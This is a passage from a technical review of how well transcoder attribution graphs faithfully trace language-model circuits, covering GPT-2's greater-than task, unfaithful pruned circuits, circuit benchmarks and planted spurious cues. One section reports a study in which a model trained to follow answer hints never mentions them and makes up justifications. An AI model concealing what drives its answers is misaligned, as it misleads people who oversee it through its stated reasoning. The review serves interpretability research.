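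The computation inside each MLP layer is less clear. Most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons hardly matter, and the ten most important together roughly pick out the later years. No single neuron can do this, because each neuron always writes the same pattern of years and varies only the pattern's strength. Hanna and colleagues could not determine exactly how the layers compute the comparison, and they say the circuit might work as a lookup table. Their experiments can therefore show that a traced circuit uses the wrong layers or skips a step, but they don't provide a list of correct features.

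### Tracing the task with transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues applied per-layer transcoders to this task in 2024. The strongest paths ran through features in layer 10, which got their input through an attention head in layer 9 that Hanna and colleagues had also identified. The most important features seemed to fire on start years in a certain range and make the model more likely to predict the years that follow.

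To compare these features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept the k features whose activity varied most across prompts and set the others to zero, then did the same with MLP 10's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. They suggest this might be because the feature raises the logits of all years about equally. But an equal rise can't by itself change which years the model prefers, so the drop may have come through MLP 11, which takes the feature's output as part of its input, or through the final normalization.

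*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the exercise with a cross-layer transcoder in 2025. The transcoder had 49,152 features per layer and ReLU activations, and Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens of web text. It had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues.

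Goodfire traced one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely outputs, it took the 16 features with the strongest edges, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed each possible end year.

The graph has a dense group of features at the "11" in the start year, with edges leading to the last position. The most influential features there make large years more likely. One of them, feature 407684, makes years above about 15 more likely and earlier ones much less likely. In ordinary text, it fires just before the largest number in a sequence, including prices and percentages. Goodfire found such features without the laborious experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed.

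| Step in GPT-2 | Per-layer transcoder (Dunefsky and colleagues) | Cross-layer transcoder (Goodfire) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention copies the start year to the last position | Recovered, with one of the known heads | Edges from the start year to the last position |
| MLP 8 acts through later MLP layers | Not reported | Not reported |
| MLPs 9 to 11 raise later years | Recovered in layer 10 | Features that raise large years, some for only a few start years |
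| Intervention to test the features | Zeroing all but the top k | None reported |

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the cross-layer circuit is faithful. Goodfire hand-picked the features it described and used the transcoder's own decoder vectors to calculate what they promote. These calculations show how the transcoder could produce a later year, but not whether GPT-2 does it the same way. Goodfire also notes that selecting features from many prompts might remove some distracting ones and give a cleaner circuit.

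### Even years and multiples of five

Some of the influential features track something other than the size of the year. Feature 399423 raises even end years and lowers odd ones when the start year is odd. It had the sixth-strongest edge, out of 146, to the output "20". In ordinary text, it fires most strongly before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd versus even as one case. Another feature raises multiples of 5, and a third raises numbers ending in 2 for some start years ending in 1.

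None of these has a clear counterpart in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, but they aren't necessarily artefacts. D adds up the probabilities of all later years, so it can't detect a preference among them. When the start year is 1711, a model has a D of 1 whether it spreads its probability evenly from 12 to 99 or uses only the even years in that range. GPT-2 could have learned to favour even years or round numbers, perhaps because they are more common in its training text.

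A researcher could first, without a transcoder, compare the probabilities GPT-2 gives to even and odd end years after odd start years and after even ones. If even end years become more likely only after odd start years, the parity feature may reflect a shortcut in the model, and ablating the feature in GPT-2 should weaken the preference. If GPT-2 has no such preference, either other components cancel the feature's effect or the effect is an artifact of the transcoder.

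Feature 402486 may help the model limit the length of the war, which the label "greater-than task" leaves out. It fires when the last two digits of the start year are below 27, and it raises the model's output for years in the same low range and lowers it for larger ones. Wars are usually short, and Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year. It therefore makes sense to raise 1712 to 1726 for a war that starts in 1711.

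### Narrow features and lookup tables

Several features affect the output only for a few start years. Feature 461858 affects it only for start years 6 to 14, and feature 349410 only for 11. Goodfire says that the narrowest ones look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons Hanna and colleagues studied.

Others raise the same end years whatever the start year. Feature 425104 raises years above 60 and so favours 62 even for a war that started in 1790. This surprised Goodfire because, in ordinary text, the feature fires on the later years in a passage full of dates. But the way Goodfire calculated a feature's effect on an end year t allows no other pattern:

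effect(t) = a · (Σ_k d(k)) · u_t

Here a is the feature's strength, d(k) is its decoder vector for layer k, and u_t is the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit for t. Only a depends on the start year, so changing the start year can change how much the feature writes but not which years' logits it raises. The comparison therefore has to come from several features together.

There are at least two ways to combine them. In an invented example with start years from 02 to 98, the first design has a feature for each year k, which fires when the start year is k or later and lowers only the logit of k. A start year of 11 activates ten features, which lower the logits of 02 through 11. The second design has a feature for each start year, which fires only for that year and lowers the logits of 02 through that year. Both designs need 97 features and give identical outputs, but the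 first has 49 active features on average and the second has one.

Training penalises active features, so it would favour the second design even if GPT-2 used the first. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think that Goodfire's features are probably narrow because of the training objective for sparse transcoders. They suggest studying graphs for many inputs to get a more general view of the circuit. That would help show how the narrow features fit together, but it wouldn't establish whether GPT-2 itself uses a lookup table.

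To help check whether the transcoder's features describe GPT-2's computation, a researcher could find the neurons in MLPs 9 to 11 that matter most for the start year 1711 and ablate them for other start years. If the same neurons matter across a wide range of years, GPT-2 uses much of the same computation for them, and features that separate the years misrepresent it. If different neurons matter for each narrow range, the transcoder's features may be a fair description.

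### A step the circuit may skip

The greater-than task also includes a step between MLP layers that a cross-layer transcoder could hide. In GPT-2, MLP 8's output indicates the start year but doesn't favour later years, while the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 do favour later years. The later layers therefore seem to compute something new rather than amplify MLP 8's output.

In Goodfire's graph, the feature with the strongest edge to "18" is number 425104, which reads the residual stream in layer 8. If Goodfire numbered the features consecutively through the layers, which is consistent with this feature's number, all nine features it describes are in layers 7 to 9. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 10 has a much larger direct effect on the output than MLP 8 or MLP 9. The nine features are hand-picked, so layers 10 and 11 may also contain important ones. But features in layers 7 to 9 can also write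 to the outputs of later layers, so the transcoder could skip the step from the start year to the years after it.

Goodfire added up each feature's decoder vectors before calculating its effect, so its results can't show which vectors produce the bias toward large years. Calculating the effect separately for each decoder vector would show this. If the layer-8 vector of feature 425104 has little bias toward large years and its vectors for layers 9 to 11 have a strong one, the feature is probably reproducing computation that the model does in those later layers.

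A second check is to compare the graph with the published patching results, which show that MLP 8 matters more through later MLP layers than directly. A circuit without edges from layer-8 features to later features would predict the opposite. Goodfire doesn't report making this comparison.

### When the reference circuit is unfaithful

A proxy task can also mislead when its reference answer is wrong. Gao's group at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find small circuits. These circuits would be tempting references for a transcoder because they are easy to read.

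A researcher who replicated the work found that the weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models at the same level of performance. But several experiments suggested that the circuits were unfaithful to the models they came from.

The first experiment used a nonsense task. The models had learned to continue sentences with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one. The researcher instead used the pruning method to search for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no model had learned to do. The search produced a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but the method could still produce a working circuit for behaviour that the model doesn't have.

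The second experiment compared parts of the model before and after pruning. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word but moved only the name's information, because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on other words. Another node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the original model. Labelling these parts by their behavior in the pruned circuit would therefore describe the original model incorrectly.

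The third experiment involved a spurious correlation in the text used for pruning. The model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The correct rule is to match the gender of the first name. The researcher pruned using only sentences where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. If Peter replaces Mia, the correct rule still gives "him" but the other rule gives "her".

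The original model was correct on 89% of sentences with opposite genders and gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when the genders matched, so it must have been using something close to the first rule. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss to count. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they implemented the second rule.

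Normalization explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes can have as much effect as many did before. When the researcher froze the normalization at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. The circuits from the larger of two models then generalized better, but those from the smaller model generalized worse, so freezing isn't a complete remedy.

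A search that removes many nodes at once can also choose removals whose effects cancel out. One proposed remedy is to test a circuit while removing random subsets of the nodes outside it, or subsets chosen to make it fail. A circuit that works only when one particular set of nodes is missing would then do badly.

These results are not direct evidence against attribution graphs, which are pruned by estimated influence rather than by searching for the subset that performs the task best. The researcher expects this to make them more faithful, though nobody had checked. The greater-than circuit is also less exposed to the problem because Hanna and colleagues tested connections individually before testing the whole circuit.

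### Several circuits with the same outputs

Experiments on very small networks that learned Boolean functions such as XOR show why good performance does not identify the right circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Its 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 connections could be kept or cut in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the researchers could examine every possible circuit.

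Several different circuits gave the right answer for all four inputs. Many were not smaller versions of one another, and some had the same number of connections in different places. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore didn't determine which one was right.

The researchers call a circuit observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the full network on every one. They first made this test stricter by adding noise to the inputs, but the two leading circuits still agreed with the network about equally well. One circuit's logits followed the network's less closely for one of the inputs, though its final yes-or-no answers matched the network's more often. The researchers then tried inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10), and still couldn't distinguish the two circuits.

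The comparison also depended on how the full network was trained. When training used almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but their ranking changed from test to test. One circuit was more robust to noise, and another did better on distant inputs. The researchers conclude that agreement on outputs is necessary but not enough to identify the right circuit.

A trained network that computes XOR perfectly may contain two redundant circuits that each compute it. A transcoder circuit that differs from the one chosen as the reference could therefore still be correct.

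### Compiled models and circuit benchmarks

Building the mechanism into a model removes much of this ambiguity. *Tracr* describes a compiler that turns a readable program into a transformer, so the program determines what the model computes at each step. Its examples include sorting, counting how often tokens occur, and checking parentheses.

The disadvantage is that compiled weights look unlike trained weights. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that this threatens the validity of any evaluation based on them. It provides 86 transformers with more realistic weights, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a circuit found in a language model. *InterpBench* plants each circuit by replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and training the model until its output matches what the program would give after the same swap. It also trains the parts outside the circuit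 to have no effect on the output.

Planting a circuit this way often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs to the collection. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8.

Other benchmarks use ordinary language models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models. Its first track tests how well methods locate the components and connections that matter for a task. The second tests how well they find a variable that the model uses, and sparse autoencoder features did no better there than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable contributions helped on the first track. That track's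 score measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour. The experiments on pruned circuits and small networks show that an unfaithful circuit can score highly on a measure of this kind.

Nobody appears to have published results for a cross-layer transcoder on Tracr models, InterpBench or MIB's circuit track. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that MIB scores whole attention heads and MLP layers. This is one obstacle, because a cross-layer feature can span several layers. For example, a feature might read at layer 3 and help predict the outputs of layers 3 to 7. Crediting it to layer 3 alone would lower the circuit's score for omitting layers 4 to 7, even if those layers only amplify what layer 3 wrote.

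The testbed in *Sparse Transformer* offers finer units. Its main model has five layers, was trained on children's stories, and activates at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, or at most 40 neurons per token. If a cross-layer transcoder predicted the outputs accurately with far fewer active features, it would have to be combining neurons, and a researcher could check whether those neurons perform the same function or form successive steps. So far, researchers have used the testbed to compare sparse autoencoders with per-layer transcoders in a single layer.

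Although the neurons in this model are known exactly, the researchers had to search for the connections that matter for a prompt. They looked for small sets of neurons that preserve the model's prediction when all other neurons are set to zero. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat", and removing them reduced that probability to a fifth. The search resembles the pruning that produced unfaithful circuits in weight-sparse models, so its circuits would need further tests before serving as references.

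A compiled model would be most useful for testing how attention limits skipped steps, which the Boolean model can't show. A researcher could compile two programs with the same two MLP steps, where only one program uses attention between the steps to fetch a value from another position. The researcher could then vary how well the residual stream predicts that value before attention fetches it, and measure how strong the correlation has to be before the transcoder starts to skip a step.

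## Proxy tasks with a planted spurious correlation

Researchers can plant a cue in a model's training data and confirm that the model relies on it. A faithful circuit for the model's answers must then include the cue. The test doesn't check the rest of the circuit, but it works on models that learn from ordinary text, even when their full mechanism can't be known. Very few published tests of this kind have used cross-layer transcoders. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, and some of the most useful designs have not yet been applied to circuits.

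### Planting the cue and building the control

A researcher could plant a cue in the film reviews by keeping only positive reviews that name the director and negative reviews that don't. A model could then reach full training accuracy by using the name, the evaluative words or both, so the researcher can't tell from training accuracy which it uses. The researcher can find out by testing the model on the two combinations left out of training, which are negative reviews that name the director and positive reviews that don't. A model that uses only the name gets all of these wrong, while a model that uses only the evaluative words gets them all right.

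Once the researcher has confirmed that the model relies on the name, someone who doesn't know the cue tries to identify it from the circuit. The control, which published tests often lack, is a second model trained on balanced data, in which all four combinations of name and sentiment are equally common. Its circuit should have no strong path from a name to the output. The control's reviews must still contain the names, because a circuit can't show a name that isn't in the input.

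The reader could receive both circuits in random order and say which model uses a cue and what the cue is. With ten independently trained pairs, someone who guessed would have about a 1% chance of choosing the right model at least nine times.

### Professors and nurses

Later work built on a task that predates cross-layer transcoders. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The 2025 version added Gemma 2 2B and a control with random features.

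The data are short professional biographies. For training, the researchers kept only the biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They left the language model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations. For testing, they used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They then traced a circuit for each classifier and examined each feature by reading the text that activated it. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit irrelevant to profession. Many of these related to gender, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set all the features they had judged irrelevant to zero and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

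The table gives accuracies on the balanced test data, in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
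|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The first row confirms that the classifiers had learned to use gender. A correct answer matches the person's gender for male professors and female nurses, but not for female professors and male nurses. Accuracy on the first two groups is therefore the profession figure plus the gender figure minus 50, which is 99.3% for Pythia. Its accuracy on the other two groups is 61.9 − 87.4 + 50 = 24.5%. This would be near zero if the classifier had used only gender, so it must have used something else as well.

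Removing the features nearly eliminated the dependence on gender in both models. In Gemma, it also lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.6% to 77.5%, but retraining the classifier restored it. The retraining data still contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could have learned to use gender again if gender had remained easy to read from the activations. It barely did, which is good evidence that the researchers had found most of the features that carried gender information.

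Another method, which uses no autoencoders, trains the classifier on how closely the model's representation of a biography matches various concept vectors. It reached 83.3% for Pythia and 90.2% for Gemma. On Gemma it did better than feature removal alone, but on both models it did worse than removal with retraining.

The task is an incomplete test of circuits. The people who judged the features had designed the experiment and knew that the cue was gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on balanced data, but they used it as a ceiling for accuracy, not as a control for the circuit. The removal also depended only on which features the circuit contained, so the accuracies would have been the same even if every edge between those features had been wrong.

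### Spurious Correlation Removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into an automatic score for autoencoders, called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They used the biographies and a set of Amazon reviews. In one version, a language model replaces the human judge. In a faster version, the researchers train a separate linear probe to predict the cue and remove the features that contribute most to it. They measure a feature's contribution by

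I = (d · P)(ā_pos − ā_neg)

where d is the feature's decoder vector, P is the probe's weight vector, and the last two terms are the feature's average strength on text with and without the cue. If a feature adds 0.5 to the gender probe's score per unit of strength, and its average strength is 3 in biographies of women and 0.2 in biographies of men, then I = 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. A feature that is equally active for both scores zero, however strong it is.

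The SCR score is the share of the lost accuracy that the removal recovers:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

All three accuracies are for the intended label, here profession, on balanced data. A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal without retraining, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label.

The formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for the Pythia result in the table and (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30 for Gemma. Gemma's score is lower because the removal also damaged its classifier's ability to recognise professions, although it left the classifier at least as independent of gender as Pythia's. A low SCR score can therefore mean either that the cue remains or that the removal also damaged the intended signal, and gender accuracy shows which.

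Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran eight evaluations, including SCR, on more than 200 autoencoders. For SCR, they removed between 5 and 500 features at a time. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained so that nested parts of the dictionary work on their own, did best on SCR although they looked slightly worse on reconstruction. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly found that autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's predictions matched others at doing so but scored notably lower on SCR.

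More recent evidence casts doubt on the score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SCR five times on one autoencoder, changing only the random seed. With 10 features removed, the average score was 0.174, and two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 removed, the required difference was 0.086. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three random starting points each. Whether 5, 10 or 50 features were removed, the variant with the best SCR score was different for each starting point.

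SCR sometimes fell as autoencoders trained, which was a worse problem than the noise. It fell with 500 features removed, and with 10 removed it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. On artificial activations with known features, SCR with many features removed was negatively correlated with how well the autoencoder had recovered those features. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use SCR to evaluate autoencoders.

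In 2024, one of the checks supporting the score was that it rose during training. Those runs lasted about 200 million tokens, and most of the gain came in the first 20 million. Chanin trained for 1.5 billion tokens in this comparison, so the score may rise early and fall later. One possible reason is that a dictionary can split gender into narrower and narrower features as it trains. Removing a fixed number of them would then remove less of the cue, even if each feature were accurate.

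*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still include the score in their evaluations. Chanin's results are evidence against using it to rank autoencoders, but they don't undermine the accuracies in the biography experiment, where the effect was large and random features had none.

### Tracing the same task with a cross-layer transcoder

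SCR would need changes before it could score a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder on the residual stream describes everything in the stream at one layer, so removing its gender features can remove gender from the classifier's input. A transcoder's features describe only the MLP layers' outputs. The word "she" also enters the stream as a token, and its information can reach the classifier through attention alone. The classifier could therefore still be biased after every gender feature of a perfectly faithful transcoder was removed. The attribution graph would show the attention route as an edge from the token "she" to the output, so a fair score would have to count token nodes as well as features.

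The tracing method for such a classifier already exists. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders that end at a linear probe's score instead of a token's logit. If the probe's weight vector is θ and the residual stream is x, the target is

S = θᵀx

Ablation tests of the graphs gave mixed results. For a toxicity probe on Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared in the probe's graph but not in the graph for the next token lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the next token's graph changed that token every time and barely moved the probe's score. For a truthfulness probe on Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the features found only in the probe's graph left its score unchanged.

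Palit and colleagues planted no cue, but their method suggests a neat version of the biography task. The biased classifier and the balanced one read the same frozen language model, so one transcoder serves both, and the two graphs differ only in the edges that end at the classifier. A researcher could trace from the difference between the two scores:

S_biased − S_balanced = (θ_biased − θ_balanced)ᵀx

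Edges in the frozen graph are linear, so a feature's edge to this target is exactly its edge to the biased score minus its edge to the balanced one. If a feature for female pronouns has edges of 1.2 and 0.2 to the two scores, its edge to the difference is 1.0. The scores need a common scale before subtraction, because a classifier with larger weights has larger edges throughout. On a good graph, the largest remaining edges should come from gender features.

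This would still be an easy test, because the whole planted shortcut lies in the classifier's weights. A researcher could find it by comparing their direction with that of a gender probe's weights. Failing the test would be a bad sign for a transcoder, but one that passed might still miss a shortcut that takes several steps inside the model. To plant that kind of shortcut, researchers have to train the language model itself.

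### A model trained to use answer hints

In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar planted a spurious correlation by using reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B on multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained hints to the answer. The trained model used the hints but never mentioned them in its written reasoning, and made up a plausible justification instead. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, which confirms that it relied on the hints.

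They then took the cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind had trained on the original Gemma 3 1B, and ran them on the modified model without retraining them. They looked for places where reconstruction was worse than on the original model. A transcoder that has learned the original model's MLP layers should make larger errors wherever training has changed the computation.

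The differences were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, one at layer 12 and one at layer 15, were active on every tested prompt in the modified model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar call them candidate parts of a circuit for hiding the hint. But the transcoders couldn't distinguish reading the hint from harmless changes, such as a new answer format. The hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth of the total change.

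That ratio also weakens one of their other conclusions. The change in reconstruction error with correct hints had a correlation of 0.971 with the change with wrong hints, and Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals the hint in the same way whatever it says. Suppose instead that most of the change is a general effect of the training, which varies with a standard deviation of 1, and that each kind of hint adds an unrelated effect with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected correlation is then

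1 / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

A correlation of 0.971 could therefore arise without any mechanism for concealment. The two features are ambiguous for a similar reason. If either feature also fires on prompts without a hint, it can't be detecting hints, though it might be part of the new style of answering.

The missing control is a second copy of Gemma trained the same way on the same questions, but with hints that point to a random option. That copy would learn the format without being trained to follow the hints. Comparing the two models would remove most of what they share and leave the effect of relying on the hint, plus chance differences between training runs. Training several copies of each kind would show how large those chance differences are.

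#### A transcoder from before the training

One advantage of using a transcoder trained only on the unmodified model is that it can't have learned the link between hint and answer from the modified model's activations. But whatever it fails to reconstruct becomes an error node in an attribution graph, where tracing stops, so the method can locate new computation without explaining it. Singhal and Kumar compared reconstruction errors and feature activity, so their results don't show whether someone reading a circuit could have discovered the hint.

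The modified model could also use the hint without adding much to the transcoder's reconstruction error. Suppose the original model already has a feature for "the answer is B", and training only teaches an attention head to copy the hinted letter to the position where the model answers. The MLP layers would then receive inputs similar to those in the original model, and the transcoder might reconstruct their outputs as well as before. Training may also shift the model's activations so that an old feature fires for reasons unrelated to its label.

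Retraining the transcoder on the modified model would turn some of the unexplained error into features, but it would also bring back the risk of an artefact, because in text full of correct hints, the hint predicts everything connected with the answer very well. A fair comparison would be to continue training the same transcoder on each modified model, with the same mixture of text, and check that the path from hint to answer appears only for the model that relies on hints.

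#### What the right circuit would look like

In this task, a correct attribution graph may show no edges from the hint to the final answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) found that a hint can change a model's answer through its written reasoning even when the model never mentions the hint. The model might read the hint, write an argument for B, and then choose B because of the argument. An attribution graph explains one token at a time, so a graph traced from the final answer could correctly show edges from the argument and none from the hint. A scorer who expected edges from the hint would wrongly count this graph as a failure.

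The researcher should therefore find out which route the model takes before reading the circuit. One test is to delete the hint, keep the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present, and check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the hint acts through the reasoning, and the relevant graph is the one for the token where the reasoning first favors B.

### Cues of different strengths

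An experiment on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model suggests how to build a set of tasks whose cues range from weak to strong. Researchers fine-tuned the model to distinguish Spanish passages with code from English prose. On Spanish prose and English code, which it had not seen in training, the model classified by language rather than by whether the text contained code.

They repeated this with 37 features, including jargon, hedging, emotional tone and lying, and tried 663 pairs in both orientations. For each pair, they measured how strongly the classifier followed feature A over feature B on the two unseen combinations. This number, D, is an average of log-odds, and one strength s per feature predicts it well:

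D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

The system rates each feature's strength, much as chess ratings do for players. On pairs held out from the fit, these strengths predicted the winning feature 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for linear probes.

A researcher could choose an intended label and then pick cues by how far their strength lies above or below it. If the log-odds were the same on both unseen combinations, the differences would translate into probabilities as follows:

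| Strength of the cue minus strength of the intended label | Probability given to the answer the cue suggests |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Running the transcoder test at each level of cue strength would show how weak a cue can get before readers of the circuit stop noticing it. Strengths for probes and for fine-tuned models were only weakly correlated, so the scale has to come from the kind of classifier being tested. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect one of them would probably follow a planted cue instead.

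When prompted to distinguish code from prose, the fine-tuned model learned that distinction from the same Spanish code and English prose. Naming a feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuned classifiers rely on it more, but hardly affected probes. A researcher could therefore fine-tune a second model on the same correlated passages with a different prompt, and use it as a control that relies on the cue to a different degree. A model trained on balanced data is still the cleaner control, because the two fine-tuned models also differ in their prompts.

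The strengths can't replace checking each trained model. When the training classes were confident, happy text and hedged, sad text, the model learned to classify by mood. When the researchers swapped the pairing, so that confident text was sad and hedged text was happy, it learned to classify by confidence. The results also call for some caution because AI agents ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed their code in detail. The person who ran the project estimated a chance of around 80% that the overall story is right.

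Nobody appears to have traced circuits in these classifiers. Code and language would be a good first pair because the unseen combinations are easy to write, and Spanish is easy to tell from English when labelling a feature.

### Checking reliance without a circuit

Models also pick up cues that nobody planted. If the control model relies on one, such as the length of a review, that cue should appear in its circuit, and a researcher who doesn't know about the cue will record a false alarm. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated way to find such cues using only the training data and the model's behaviour.

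The pipeline has a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then looks at examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label it predicts. If naming the director predicts a positive review, for example, these are negative reviews that name the director. A model that relies on the name should call them positive more often than negative reviews without a name. For patterns that pass this test, another language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving its meaning, and the pipeline measures how far the tested model's probability for the associated label falls.

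Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher in pairs that contain the word "never", but that doesn't show whether a given model uses the word. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both are older language models trained on the same pairs. RoBERTa didn't rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. On two datasets of film reviews, the pipeline found no pattern that the models relied on, and training to reduce reliance on the candidates didn't help.

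Comparing BERT and RoBERTa would be a natural test for transcoders, because both models' training data contained the same correlation but only BERT used it. The test would first require training comparable transcoders for the two models on the same sentence pairs. If "never" is among the confirmed patterns, an edge from "never" to "contradiction" should then appear for BERT and be absent or weak for RoBERTa. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't fully replace a test on two models that differ only in the planted cue.

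The edits are less precise than deleting a name from a template. When several confirmed patterns occur in one text, the pipeline removes them together by default, so part of the measured effect may come from a different pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version on a dataset of online comments that removes one pattern and preserves the rest. A researcher would need that version to score individual edges in a circuit.

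## Changing the transcoder when its circuits fail

A failed test doesn't always mean the transcoder should be retrained. If the model really uses the director's name, the edge is correct. If only the label is wrong, it can be corrected without retraining. Retraining makes sense when an edge has no counterpart in the model or the circuit leaves out a step the model performs.

The simplest fix for the name feature in the film reviews is to change the training text. If half of the reviews that name the director are unfavourable, the MLP layer's average output on them is 0, so a feature that fires on the name no longer reduces the error. A weaker sparsity penalty could also help, but it would leave more features active.

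Most proposals for changing the design target skipped steps instead. Lange and colleagues suggested several of them but had not systematically tested any.

### Tracing the prompt with per-layer transcoders

Switching to per-layer transcoders requires no training if someone has already released them for the model, as Google has for Gemma 2 2B. A per-layer feature can't write directly to a later MLP layer's output, so the graph is more likely to show intermediate steps. The graph will also be longer and contain copies of features that persist across layers.

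When the two graphs disagree, a researcher can't tell from the comparison which is right, but can use it to decide what to test. If an intermediate feature appears only in the per-layer graph, the researcher can ablate that feature in the original model, then cut the connection between the layers.

Some of these features also copy a single neuron in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in the last third of layers, such features made up at least 40% of the graph nodes for all but one of the per-layer transcoders they tested, and about 38% for the exception. In early layers, the share was at most a third. If the disputed feature copies a neuron, the researcher can ablate that neuron, which tests part of the model rather than part of the transcoder.

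Researchers can also trace neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for a direction associated with distress in Gemma 3 27B and selected 41 neurons. Multiplying those neurons' output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 from 66% to 31%, and barely changed the model's scores on two general benchmarks. The drawback is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

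### Penalising each layer's decoder separately

To remove the √N advantage for features that write to many layers, Lange and colleagues propose adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking their joined length. If d(k) is the feature's decoder vector for layer k and a is its strength, the penalty changes from

λ tanh(c · a · √(Σ_k ‖d(k)‖²))

to

λ tanh(c · a · Σ_k ‖d(k)‖).

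The change is a small edit to the loss, but it requires a new training run. Because the tanh still levels off for strong features, one could go further and apply it to each layer separately:

λ Σ_k tanh(c · a · ‖d(k)‖).

The table gives the penalty, in multiples of λ, for one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers.

| c × strength | Joined length | Summed lengths | Separate tanh for each layer |
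|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
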